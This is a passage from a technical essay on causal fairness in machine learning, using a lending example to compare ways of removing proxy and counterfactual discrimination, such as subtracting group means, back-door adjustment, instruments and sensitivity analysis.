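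The theorem allows any r, so the lender can feed the adjusted savings into a neural network or approve everyone above a cutoff. Subtracting observed group means didn't allow this. In the college example, the adjusted scores had equal averages but different spreads, so a cutoff treated the groups very differently. When the proxy's effect is additive, the spread can't change with the proxy, because an individual who moves keeps exactly the same adjusted savings. This is more than the definition requires.

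The adjusted savings still differ between the people who actually live in the two postcodes. They average +1.2 in North and −1.2 in South, because more of South's residents belong to the group with lower wages. An older criterion by Calders and Verwer requires equal average predictions across observed populations, and this score fails it when the populations are the two postcodes. To satisfy it, the lender would have to subtract the observed means, 9.2 and 4.8. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against using these in place of the interventional means when a confounder is present.

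### When the proxy does more than shift the feature

Without additivity, a weaker guarantee still holds for linear predictions. By Proposition 3, R = λ(X − E[X | do(P)]) + c shows no proxy discrimination in expectation. Under do(P = p), the average of X is E[X | do(P = p)] by definition, so the term in parentheses averages zero and R averages c for every p. The same argument, using observed values instead of interventions, gave every linear score equal group averages.

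Predictions can still depend heavily on the proxy when their averages agree. Suppose that living in South halves a person's savings instead of lowering them by 2, and that if everyone lived in North, savings would be normally distributed with mean 8 and standard deviation 3. The interventional means are then 8 for North and 4 for South. Subtracting them makes the average zero in both cases, but the standard deviation is still 3 for North and 1.5 for South.

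A minimum adjusted savings of 3 for approval is one standard deviation above the mean in North and two in South. With this cutoff, the lender would approve 15.9% of applicants if everyone were in North and 2.3% if everyone were in South.

Here the lender should divide instead of subtracting. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Kilbertus points out that if the proxy enters only as a factor that is never zero, dividing by that factor removes its influence. Dividing savings by the interventional mean gives the same number wherever the applicant lives. A person with 14 in North would have 7 in South, and 14/8 equals 7/4. Taking logarithms also works if savings are positive, because it turns the factor into a shift. Whether an effect is additive can therefore depend on the feature's scale.

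Some effects can't be removed this way. In Kilbertus's example, the prediction depends on the proxy P through sin(e^(X₁·P)), where X₁ is another feature, and it isn't clear how a model could neutralize P by receiving it as a separate input.

A more ordinary problem arises when the proxy affects some people more than others. Suppose living in South reduces savings by 1 for people with A = 0 and by 3 for people with A = 1, perhaps because landlords there charge the second group more. If the two groups are equally large, the average reduction is still 2 and the interventional means are still 8 and 6. After subtraction, moving from North to South raises adjusted savings by 1 for a person with A = 0 and lowers them by 1 for a person with A = 1. To cancel both effects, the lender would need a different correction for each group, so it would have to ask applicants for their ethnicity.

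### Must a fair prediction take this form?

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove a partial converse to Theorem 2. Suppose the proxy's effect on X is additive and linear, and the prediction has the form

R = k(s(W) + μ_R P)

after we trace X back to its causes, where k is smooth and strictly monotonic. (A strictly monotonic function always rises or always falls.) If R is free of proxy discrimination, then it has to be a function of X − E[X | do(P)].

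The proof reverses the linear derivation. Because k is strictly monotonic, it is invertible, so the quantity inside the brackets must also have the same distribution for every p. Changing p shifts that quantity by μ_R times the change in p. This shift must be zero, so μ_R = 0, and the direct weight on P therefore exactly offsets P's effect through X.

This covers logistic regression, where k is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. A regulator who trusts the lender's causal model could therefore check a logistic regression fitted on postcode and savings by seeing whether the coefficient on South is twice the one on savings.

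The restriction to monotonic functions is necessary. Let Z be the lender's adjusted savings, code P as −1 for North and +1 for South, and take the score |Z + P|. If the noise N is symmetric around zero, so is Z, and |Z − 1| then has the same distribution as |Z + 1|. Most people's scores change when they move, but the gains and losses balance out across the population, so the score passes the test for proxy discrimination.

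### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, object to criteria that allow this kind of balancing. A rule that only equalizes predictions under interventions on the attribute, they point out, could strongly favor half of the individuals and strongly disfavor the other half. Their own criterion is about each person. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have had the same distribution had that person's protected attribute been different:

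Pr(R_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(R_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a) for all y and a′.

The subscript A←a′ means that we compute R in a world where the attribute is a′. To do this, we first use what we observe about the person to infer their noise terms. We then set the attribute to a′ in the equations and recompute everything that depends on it.

For example, suppose an applicant from the group A = 0 lives in North and has savings of 7. The savings equation gives N = 7 − 10 = −3. With A = 1 and the same noise, this person would have savings of 3 in North or 1 in South. A counterfactually fair score must be the same in each case, so it can't use unadjusted savings.

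Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the attribute doesn't influence. Often there are few of these among the recorded features. They therefore suggest three levels of assumptions:

1. Use only recorded variables that the attribute doesn't influence.
2. Postulate a hidden variable, such as a student's knowledge, and infer it from the data.
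3. Assume that each variable equals a function of its direct causes, or parents, plus an error, and predict from the errors.

The third level resembles subtracting a mean, and in the simplest graph the two are nearly the same. In Kusner and colleagues' main example, a law school wants to predict students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data on 21,790 students. The graph for the third level has arrows from race and sex to each of the grades and scores, and no other arrows between recorded variables. Kusner and colleagues regress earlier grades and exam scores on race and sex and predict from the residuals. These residuals are the adjusted features, except that a regression without interactions doesn't fit a separate mean for every combination of race and sex.

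The typical prediction error (root mean squared error) was 0.873 with all features including race and sex, 0.894 with only race and sex deleted, 0.918 with the residuals, and 0.929 with an inferred hidden "knowledge" variable. The error was about 5% higher with the residuals than with all features. The counterfactual fairness of the residuals depends on whether the assumed graph is right, which these figures do not test.

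In another of their examples, including the attribute is fairer than leaving it out. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer who prices by color alone overcharges them. If all effects are linear, regressing accidents on both color and race removes the part of the color preference that comes from race, and what remains measures aggressiveness. Ordinary fitting works here, unlike in the lender's case, because race has no effect on the outcome.

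### Residuals taken parent by parent

The two kinds of residual come apart once one feature influences another. Let A be 0 or 1, let N₁ and N₂ be independent standard normal noise terms, and let

X₁ := A + N₁

X₂ := X₁² + N₂.

The attribute affects X₂ only through X₁. Subtracting the group mean from X₁ leaves N₁ − E[N₁] = N₁, which has nothing to do with A. For X₂, the group means are 1 when A = 0 and 2 when A = 1, and subtracting them gives

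X₂ − E[X₂ | A = 0] = N₁² − 1 + N₂

X₂ − E[X₂ | A = 1] = N₁² + 2N₁ − 1 + N₂.

Both expressions average zero, but the second contains an extra 2N₁. The variances of N₁², 2N₁ and N₂ are 2, 4 and 1, respectively. Since N₁² and 2N₁ are uncorrelated, the adjusted feature has variance 2 + 1 = 3 when A = 0 and 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 when A = 1.

So the attribute still affects the adjusted feature. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the feature by 2 for a person with N₁ = 1 and lowers it by 2 for a person with N₁ = −1. A linear score has the same average in both groups, as we would expect from Proposition 3, but a cutoff would treat the groups differently.

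Kusner and colleagues' method subtracts from each variable the value predicted from its parents. The only parent of X₂ is X₁, so the residual is X₂ − X₁² = N₂. The attribute A influences neither N₂ nor N₁ from the first equation, so any function of these two inputs is counterfactually fair. The inputs also retain everything about X₁ and X₂ that didn't come from A.

To subtract parent by parent, the modeller has to know which variables influence which, and in what form, whereas subtracting group means requires knowing only each person's group. In this example, the unequal variances would at least show that X₂ isn't a group mean plus an error independent of the group, but often there is no such warning. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, so that even experiments on every variable couldn't determine which is right.

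Counterfactual fairness also removes more than Kilbertus and colleagues intended. In the lender example, the parent-by-parent residual of savings is just N, which removes the effects of both postcode and wages. A lender who accepts differences due to wages would find this excessive.

### Can anyone intervene on race?

Counterfactual fairness requires us to imagine a person with a different race or sex, which can be hard to make sense of. Kilbertus describes an employer who rejects a pregnant woman's job application. We could ask how she would have fared as a man, but it isn't clear whether this man was born male or only appeared male to the employer, or whether he is pregnant.

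Some statisticians reject such questions altogether because they hold that an effect is well defined only if someone could, at least in principle, change the cause. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) links this position to Paul Holland's 1986 maxim "no causation without manipulation" and traces its roots to an earlier text on experimental design. A milder response is to look for factors that people can change. In *Rejoinder*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) aim to interpret the race coefficient in a regression causally without imagining an intervention on race.

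Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a deeper objection, which would hold even if we could carry out any intervention. Causal graphs assume modularity, which means that each arrow is a separate mechanism we could change while leaving the others intact. They argue that race and sex violate this assumption, because many of the supposed effects of race and sex are part of what race and sex are.

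They compare sex to Catholicism. Belief in the infallibility of the Pope is part of what Catholicism is, not an effect of being Catholic in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. It therefore makes little sense to ask for the effect of being Catholic with all such beliefs removed. Similarly, they argue, the fact that more men than women apply to math departments is part of the social meaning of sex. A graph with an arrow from sex to choice of department wrongly treats them as two separate things.

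Kilbertus and colleagues propose intervening on the proxy. An employer can randomize the names on applications without changing any applicant's race, and researchers have done so. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, recount a well-known study in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than the others.

The mathematics supports this answer, because neither the definition of proxy discrimination nor the proof of Theorem 2 uses interventions on A. We could replace A with any other common cause of postcode and savings, such as parental wealth, and every step would still hold.

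But the objection can also apply to the proxies themselves. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann count the "language of proxies" among the practices that rest on the same mistake. If names and neighborhoods are part of what race is in a society, a name may not keep its meaning when we separate it from race.

This seems a more serious problem for names than for the lender's postcode. The lender needs to know how one applicant's savings would change if their rent and insurance premium were different, and the answer doesn't depend on what ethnicity consists of. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that changing a single feature of a single person is easy to imagine. But a name affects an employer mostly through what it signals about race, so the experiment measures how employers react to perceived race.

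Kusner and colleagues accept that reading. They defend treating race as a cause, and regard an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be feasible even if nobody could make them all at once. Randomizing applicants' names then intervenes on one aspect of race, its perception. Kilbertus adds that such an experiment doesn't capture discrimination that applicants faced before they applied.

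Mossé and colleagues think that turning to perceptions or signals doesn't solve the problem, and propose to describe race at two levels. They compare it to a bird trained to peck at red objects. If the bird pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is crimson and because it is red, since crimson is a shade of red. Similarly, race can be a cause at the higher level, and changing it means changing some of the lower-level features that constitute it, such as names or social norms. It is then no more surprising that we can't change race on its own than that we can't make something red without giving it a particular shade.

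Someone still has to decide which features constitute race, and different choices can lead to different conclusions about whether discrimination occurred. Mossé and colleagues accept this, and want researchers to state their choice openly so that others can challenge it. A lender who lists proxies faces a similar decision.

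## Causal graphs in which the observed mean is enough

Theorem 2 requires the interventional mean, E[X | do(P)], but records give only the observed mean, E[X | P]. When are the two equal, so that the lender can subtract the observed mean instead?

### A condition on the proxy's ancestors

The ancestors of P are all the variables from which a directed path leads to P. Kilbertus and colleagues require that every directed path from an ancestor of P to X passes through P. Whatever steers people toward a postcode may then affect their savings, but only by way of the postcode. They draw two corollaries from this condition:

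- Corollary 1: if the effect of P on X is additive, any prediction computed from X − E[X | P] is free of proxy discrimination.
- Corollary 2: without additivity, any linear prediction computed from X − E[X | P] is free of proxy discrimination in expectation.

In both cases the lender can fit the model on ordinary records of postcode, savings and repayment, and doesn't need to know anyone's ethnicity.

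To see why the condition is enough, write X = f(P, W), where W again stands for all the causes of X other than P, traced back to their origins. Under the condition, nothing in W is also a cause of P, so W is independent of P. Learning that someone lives in South then changes nothing about W, and neither does moving them there. Therefore

E[X | P = p] = E[f(p, W)] = E[X | do(P = p)].

Corollary 1 now follows from Theorem 2, and Corollary 2 from Proposition 3.

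The published statement mistakenly refers to the graph in which the intervention has already removed the arrows into P. P has no ancestors in that graph, so the condition would hold trivially in every example, including those where the two means differ. The proof works only if we check the condition on the original graph and count the noise terms as ancestors. If savings determine where people live, the noise in savings is an ancestor of P and reaches X without passing through P, so the condition correctly fails.

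### Four graphs for the lender

The table applies the subtraction to four versions of the lending example. In each, ethnicity is related to postcode and the residents of South have lower savings. The last column is the change in an applicant's adjusted savings when they move from North to South, which should be zero.

| Graph | Effect of moving on savings | Observed difference, South minus North | Effect of moving on adjusted savings |
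|---|---|---|---|
| A → P → X | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| A → P → X, A → X | −2 | −4.4 | +2.4 |
| A → P, A → X | 0 | −2.4 | +2.4 |
| A → X → P, A → P | 0 | −4.4 | +4.4 |

The first graph is a chain. Living in South lowers X by 2, and the two groups have the same wages, so X := 10 − 2P + N. Subtracting the observed mean leaves only the noise N, which depends on neither postcode nor ethnicity.

A lender who has recorded ethnicity can test for a chain, because the two groups should then have the same average savings within each postcode. In the original records, the groups average 10 and 6 in North, which rules out a chain. The test would usually detect a hidden common cause of postcode and savings as well. Suppose having poor parents both lowers people's savings and makes them more likely to live in South. In the group that rarely lives there, the members who do would more often have poor parents than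 their neighbors, so their average savings would be lower. The test assumes that ethnicity shares no hidden causes with postcode or savings.

The second graph is the original example. Moving to South lowers savings by 2, but the lender subtracts 4.4 less there, so adjusted savings rise by 2.4. The adjustment reverses the postcode's influence and makes it slightly larger. Kilbertus and colleagues note that the two means agree in this graph only if one of the arrows A → P and A → X is missing.

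In the third graph the postcode has no effect on savings, so a lender who leaves the postcode out of the model has no proxy discrimination to remove. Subtracting the average savings in each area introduces such discrimination. The averages differ, at 9.2 in North and 6.8 in South, only because more people with low wages live in South. If two applicants from the same group both have savings of 7 and differ only in address, the one in North gets an adjusted value of −2.2 and the one in South gets +0.2. The fourth graph, in which savings affect where people can afford to live, has the same problem on a larger scale.

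### No association and no influence

A linear version of the second graph shows what each kind of subtraction does. To keep the algebra short, let A be a number instead of a group label, and let

P := A + N_P

X := A + 0.5P + N_X,

where A, N_P and N_X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X = 1.5A + 0.5N_P + N_X.

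The variance of P is 2 and its covariance with X is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the regression of X on P has a slope of 2/2 = 1 and E[X | P] = P. Half of this slope is the effect of P. The other half arises because people with a high P also tend to have a high A, with E[A | P] = P/2. Conditioning on the attribute instead gives E[X | A] = 1.5A.

| Feature | Effect of raising P by 1 | Covariance with P | Covariance with A |
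|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| X − E[X \| P] = X − P | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X − 0.5P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X − E[X \| A] = X − 1.5A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Subtracting the observed mean makes the feature uncorrelated with the proxy, but the proxy still influences it as strongly as before, in the opposite direction. Subtracting 0.5P removes the influence and leaves A + N_X, which still correlates with P because A affects both. Subtracting the mean given A leaves the proxy's influence unchanged.

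Removing the association with the proxy is therefore a different goal from removing its influence. The lender should subtract P if people in different postcodes should get the same average score, or 0.5P if a person's address should not affect their score. Subtracting 0.5P + A would put a zero in all three columns, but it would leave only N_X, which has a variance of 1, compared with 2 for X − 0.5P and 3.5 for X. It would also remove the direct effect of A, which the benevolent viewpoint allows.

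The lender can't tell from the records of P and X alone which subtraction removes the proxy's influence. Suppose there were no confounder, P had a variance of 2, and savings followed X := P + N with a noise variance of 1.5. The joint distribution of P and X would be the same as above, but subtracting P would be correct. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, make the general point that statistical measures can't distinguish between causal mechanisms, even with unlimited data.

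### When the attribute has no causes in the graph

The mean given the protected attribute A is enough when the same condition holds with A in place of P. It always holds if A has no causes in the graph. The observed group means then equal the interventional means. Subtracting them removes A's influence along every path if A's total effect is additive, and removes it on average otherwise.

The lender's case isn't quite additive. Changing everyone's group from A = 0 to A = 1, with their noise terms held fixed, would move 60% of people from North to South. Their savings would fall by 6 and their group mean by 5.2, so their adjusted savings would fall by 0.8. For the other 40%, whose region doesn't change, savings would fall by 4 and adjusted savings would rise by 1.2, so the average change in adjusted savings across everyone would be zero.

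It may not be realistic to assume that nothing causes the attribute A. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, call this assumption ancestral closure. They also require that A shares no hidden cause with another variable. Together with independent noise terms, these assumptions imply that group membership works like treatment in a randomized trial, so if members of one group had been born into the other, they would on average look like its actual members.

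For birth sex in a whole population, this is a reasonable approximation. Fawkes and colleagues reject it for race, because a child's race correlates with the family's education, wealth and neighborhood, which affect almost everything measured later. Adding the parents' race to the graph doesn't help, because it correlates with the same things one generation earlier. A difference between racial group means therefore mixes the effects of race with those of family background. Someone who regards inherited disadvantage as part of what race is may want to subtract both, but the causal graph no longer justifies doing so.

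### Samples of approved borrowers

Even if the graph for the whole population is a chain, the observed means can be wrong in a sample selected on savings. For example, if X := 10 − 2P + N as before, and N is −4, 0 or 4 with equal probability, people in North have savings of 6, 10 or 14, and people in South have 4, 8 or 12. If a bank approves everyone with savings of at least 5, the approved borrowers average 10 in North and (8 + 12)/2 = 10 in South. A lender who computes the means from these borrowers finds no difference between them, so subtracting them leaves the full effect of the postcode.

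The problem is worse if the bank required higher savings in South. With a minimum of 9 there, only the people with 12 are approved. They average 2 more than the approved borrowers in North, so living in South now seems to raise savings by 2. After the lender subtracts these means, moving to South lowers adjusted savings by 4, while it lowers actual savings by only 2.

The lender can avoid this by computing the means from all applicants, since the application forms contain everyone's savings and postcode. Repayment is harder to handle, because the lender observes it only for people who got a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that naive ways of handling such missing outcomes don't guarantee fairness over time. These methods can make the predictions inaccurate, but Theorem 2 still holds because it allows any function of the correctly adjusted savings.

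According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), the best model fitted on a selected sample also works for everyone if selection carries no further information about the outcome once we know the model's inputs. A model that uses savings and postcode meets this condition if the bank approved people on those two variables alone. A model that receives only adjusted savings generally doesn't, because among people with the same adjusted savings, the approved ones tend to have higher actual savings and so are probably more likely to repay.

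Applicants are also a selected group. Fawkes and colleagues show that this selection undermines the comparison with a randomized trial even when the attribute is birth sex. Everyone in the law school data that Kusner and colleagues used had finished college and taken the entrance exam. If society discourages women from a legal career, some of the men in the data would never have applied had they been born female, so the average woman in the data isn't a good guide to how those men would have turned out.

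Sometimes the data contradict the assumption. The Adult dataset includes only people with positive working hours and earnings above $100 a year, and Fawkes and colleagues estimate that women were 0.475 times as likely as men to be in it. A woman who meets the criteria is certain to be included. If the group differences in the sample were effects of sex, her chance of being included had she been born male would be 1/0.475, or about 2.1, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

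Their example of a disability shows how subtracting group means can then be unfair to individuals. Suppose a disability halves the time a person can study each day. Someone who still finishes college and does well enough to apply to law school is probably exceptional, and without the disability would have outperformed most other applicants. The adjustment compares this person only with other disabled applicants, who faced the same obstacle, and may treat them as average.

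### Repairing the subtraction when the attribute is on file

If A is the only confounder and the lender has recorded it, a regression of X on both P and A separates their effects. In the linear example, the regression gives coefficients of 0.5 for P and 1 for A. The lender then subtracts 0.5P from X, which leaves A's contribution in place.

The general version is the back-door formula:

E[X | do(P = p)] = Σₐ Pr(A = a) · E[X | P = p, A = a].

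This is the calculation that gave the interventional means of 8 and 6 in the original example.

If the effect of the postcode differs between groups, the formula and the regression can give different results. The formula weights each group only by its size, while a regression with one coefficient for the postcode also gives more weight to groups that are spread evenly over the postcodes.

This repair needs less information about new applicants than subtracting the mean given A, because they have to give an address but not an ethnic group. The lender uses ethnicity only to estimate the correction, which is again a table with one entry per postcode. The estimates could come from a separate survey, provided it covers a comparable population.

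The lender has to hold fixed enough variables to block every path that connects P and X through an arrow into P. These variables must not include consequences of P. The postcode affects savings partly through rent, for example, so holding rent fixed would leave out part of the effect. Members of every group must also live in every postcode. If nobody with A = 0 lived in South, one of the averages in the formula would be missing, and the lender could fill it in only by assuming something such as additivity.

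A hidden common cause defeats the repair. Suppose parental wealth, U, also affects both variables:

P := A + U + N_P

X := A + U + 0.5P + N_X,

where U also has a variance of 1 and is independent of the rest. Within a given value of A, the variance of P is 2 and its covariance with X is 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2. The regression on P and A therefore gives P a coefficient of 1, when its effect is still 0.5. Subtracting P would again reverse the proxy's influence, even though the lender has taken A into account.

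### Instruments

An instrument can sometimes recover the proxy's effect on the feature without data on the hidden cause. It is a variable that affects the proxy, shares no causes with the feature, and affects the feature only through the proxy. Suppose a city holds a lottery for flats in North. The share of people living in North is 30 percentage points higher among winners than among losers, and winners' savings are 0.6 higher on average. If the lottery affects savings only through the address, the 30-point difference in address produced the 0.6 difference in savings, so living in North raises savings by 0.6/0.3 = 2.

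Good instruments are rare. If the lottery flats also have subsidized rents, winning raises savings directly and the estimate is too high. If the lottery hardly changes where people live, the lender divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies errors. And if the postcode's effect varies between people, the estimate applies at best to people who moved because of the lottery.

The protected attribute can serve as an instrument, but only if it has no direct effect on the feature. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) make this point in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, using a linear model of law school applicants with race, college grades and an entrance exam. If race affected the exam score only through grades, the data would determine how strongly hidden causes connect grades and exam scores. This approach fails badly in the lender's example. The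 groups differ by 5.2 in savings and by 60 percentage points in where they live, which would imply a postcode effect of 5.2/0.6 = 8.7. The actual effect is only 2, because most of the difference in savings comes from wages.

### How much hidden confounding would matter

Without an instrument, the lender can still ask how the answer changes with the strength of a hidden common cause. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise in P and the noise in X that such a cause produces. In a linear model, the effect of the proxy is then

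β = s − (ρ / √(1 − ρ²)) · √v / σ_P,

where s is the coefficient of P in the regression on P and A, v is the variance of X that this regression leaves unexplained, and σ_P is the standard deviation of P within a given value of A.

In the example with parental wealth, s = 1, v = 1.5 and σ_P² = 2. The implied effect is 1 for ρ = 0, 0.78 for ρ = 0.25, and 0.5 for the true correlation, ρ = 0.5. It reaches zero at about ρ = 0.76. All of these values fit the records equally well, so someone who knows the housing market has to judge which are plausible. If the plausible values of ρ lie between 0 and 0.5, the lender can subtract 0.75P and be sure that raising the proxy by 1 changes the adjusted feature by no more than 0.25.

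*Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) also uses a single parameter between −1 and 1. Other methods make no assumption about the hidden cause. For yes-or-no variables, *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) gives bounds that widen from a single value to the interval the data imply without any such assumption. For example, suppose 20% of all applicants live in South and have high savings, and 30% live in South and have low savings. Without confounding, 40% of applicants would have high savings if they all lived in South. Without any assumption about confounding, the figure could be between 20% and 70%.

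Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues apply the idea to counterfactual fairness. Their procedure for the law school data has four steps:

1. Fit a model in which race affects college grades and exam scores, grades affect exam scores, and the two error terms are independent. Train a predictor of first-year grades on the residuals.
2. Refit the model with a chosen correlation p between the error terms.
3. Use the second model to compute each student's grades and score had their race been different, and convert these into residuals with the first model.
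4. Compare the predictor's output for the actual and the counterfactual residuals, and average the squared differences.

If the first model were correct, the result would be zero. With two features, the largest unfairness within a given limit on p occurs at the limit. With more than two, it may occur below the limit, so the search over possible correlations uses gradient ascent.

In the law school data, the measured unfairness rises quickly as p moves away from zero, slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and quickly again near 1. Negative correlations produce less unfairness. The suspected cause of the first jump is a small misspecification of the model, and that of the last is numerical instability. The pattern was similar in a second test, which used a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service to predict health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organization.

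I suspect that these curves understate the problems a hidden cause would create when correcting for a proxy. In a fully linear version of the law school model, the measured unfairness would be exactly zero for every p. Nothing causes race in that model, so the group differences in grades and scores are the total effects of race, however the errors correlate, and the residuals remove those differences. Hidden confounding would distort the lender's correction for a postcode, however, because it directly changes the estimated effect of P.

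Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues also report that ordinary predictors, with or without race as an input, were less fair at every correlation they tried. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because, for the ordinary predictors, they measured how far the output was from the fair predictor's output, rather than how much it changed when a student's race changed.

Regulators could ask for this kind of curve in an audit. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports one for a ruling of non-compliance. The lower end of the 95% interval stayed above the 0.05 threshold at every strength of confounding tested, and was about 0.21 at the strongest.

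### When parts of the graph are unknown

So far we have assumed that the lender knows which way the arrows point. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) notes that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs. Causal discovery algorithms narrow these down by testing which variables are independent or by scoring how well each graph fits the data. Usually several graphs fit equally well, and some arrows could point either way.

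One response is to minimize the largest influence that could remain. Suppose the lender knows that the postcode either lowers savings by 2 or has no effect. Adding 2 for applicants in South removes the influence in the first case but creates an influence of 2 in the second. Adding 1 leaves an influence of size 1 in either case.

In *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, Chikahara (2026) bases a training method on this principle. The method aims to keep the distribution of predictions the same when the protected attribute is set to different values and any features the modeller considers legitimate are held fixed. It first learns a graph over groups of variables, which takes far fewer independence tests than learning one over single variables. It then lists the sets of variables that might be the right ones to adjust for in a back-door formula, and penalizes the model for the largest unfairness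 that any of these sets implies.

On the German credit dataset, Chikahara reports an AUC of 0.760 and an unfairness of 0.065 for the method. A model with all features scored 0.762 and 0.173, and deleting the protected attributes gave 0.695 and 0.101. On Adult, the method's unfairness was 0.014, compared with 0.018 after deletion, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. These scores rely on causal graphs from earlier papers, since the true graphs are unknown. The method also assumes no hidden common causes, so it wouldn't help a lender who worries that parental wealth is one.

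Valério and colleagues measure how much an audit of an unmodified model depends on the causal graph. They resample the data 100 times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample, and collect every graph that fits. For each graph, they compute how often a prediction would switch if the protected attribute were different, and they report the range.

A simulation with one attribute and two features yielded 327 graphs. Adding the assumption that neither feature can cause the attribute reduced this to 109 and cut the average variance of a logistic regression's counterfactual scores from 0.0126 to 0.0006. That assumption is often easy to defend. Forbidding the arrow from the attribute to the first feature lowered the variance further, to 0.0001, but it also lowered the measured discrimination. A narrow range of scores can therefore result from a strong assumption as well as from good evidence.

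Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, also allow for hidden common causes. Their algorithm finds the graphs compatible with the data, discards those that contradict what experts know, and samples the possible values of a fairness measure under each remaining graph. This gives an interval instead of a single number. The algorithm works for categorical data and doesn't assume linear effects.

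They applied it to the COMPAS risk scores and separated the direct and indirect effects of race from a "spurious" part, which comes from common causes of race and the score, such as birthplace. The spurious part was positive for African-American defendants compared with all others. Subtracting each racial group's average score would remove this part too, although it isn't an effect of race.

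## Residual features compared with averaging out the attribute

Subtracting group means is one way to use a recorded attribute to correct a model. Economists and actuaries more often average the attribute out. They train a model with the attribute included, then predict as if everyone had the same average value of it. Supporters of each method say it removes "proxy effects", but the two methods remove different things, and their predictions can differ greatly.

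### Two meanings of "proxy effect"

Suppose the attribute A divides a population into two equal groups, and

X = 2A + N

Y = X + A + e,

where N and e are independent noise terms that average zero, and N has variance 1. The feature X averages 0 in the group A = 0 and 2 in the group A = 1. The outcome Y rises by 1 with each unit of X, and it is higher by a further 1 for everyone in the group A = 1.

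A model that receives only X will give it a weight above 1, because a high X also suggests that the person belongs to group A = 1. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, call this inflated weight a proxy effect. But even with the correct weight of 1, the average predictions for the two groups would differ by 2, because their average values of X differ by 2. People who object to this remaining gap also call it a proxy effect. Whether the gap is a fault depends on why the groups differ.

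Neither is the same as proxy discrimination in Kilbertus and colleagues' sense, which depends on the effect of changing the proxy.

### Omitted-variable bias

Econometricians call the error in the weight omitted-variable bias. To derive it, write the regression with the attribute as Y = c + βX + δA + e, and the best linear guess of the attribute from the feature as A = k + αX + v, where v is uncorrelated with X. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

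Y = (c + δk) + (β + δα)X + (δv + e).

The last bracket is uncorrelated with X, so a regression of Y on X alone gives the coefficient β + δα instead of β. The bias δα is zero only if the attribute adds nothing to the prediction once X is known (δ = 0) or is uncorrelated with X (α = 0). In the example, X and A have a covariance of 0.5 and X has a variance of 2, so α = 0.25 and the coefficient is 1.25. Yang and Dobbie point out that this is a mechanical property of regression and holds whether or not X causes Y.

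The bias also widens the gap between groups. If λ is the difference between the group averages of X, the gap in average predictions is

(β + δα)λ = βλ + δr²,

where r² is the share of the variance in A that X explains. Deleting the attribute therefore lets a share r² of its direct effect δ back in. Here r² = 0.5, and the gap is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Most of the gap that Isley and colleagues injected into admissions scores came back in the same way.

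### The same coefficient in two different predictions

Including A in the regression removes the bias. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, named after three economists, gives another way to get the same coefficient: regress X on A, keep the residual U, and regress Y on U alone. To see why this works, substitute X = m + λA + U into the equation for Y:

Y = (c + βm) + βU + (βλ + δ)A + e.

The residual U is uncorrelated with A by construction and with e by assumption, so leaving A out of this regression doesn't bias the coefficient on U. The theorem also applies to several features if the modeller replaces each with its residual. With two groups, U is the adjusted feature X − E[X | A].

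So a model trained on the adjusted feature and a model trained on X and A together find the same β. They differ in what they multiply by it:

Averaging out: R = c + βX + δE[A]

Residual feature: R = E[Y] + β(X − E[X | A])

The table compares four predictors in the example. "Extra error" is the increase in average squared error over the full model.

| Predictor | Formula | Weight on X | Gap in average predictions | Extra error |
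|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | X + A | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Omitting A | 0.25 + 1.25X | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| Averaging out A | 0.5 + X | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Residual feature | 1.5 + (X − 2A) | 1 | 0 | 2.25 |

Averaging out removes only the direct effect of A, which raises the mean squared error by δ² times the variance of A, or 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. The residual feature removes the entire gap of 3, which raises the error by 3² × 0.25 = 2.25. By Hounzinhin and colleagues' formula, this is the smallest increase possible for any predictor that equalizes the averages.

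The methods also treat individuals differently. Two people with X = 2, one from each group, have expected outcomes of 2 (if A = 0) and 3 (if A = 1). Averaging out predicts 2.5 for both. Using the residual feature predicts 3.5 for the first person and 1.5 for the second, which ranks them in the wrong order.

If the groups have the same average X, λ and α are both zero. Omitting the attribute, averaging it out and using the residual then all give the same predictions.

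### From unemployment services to insurance prices

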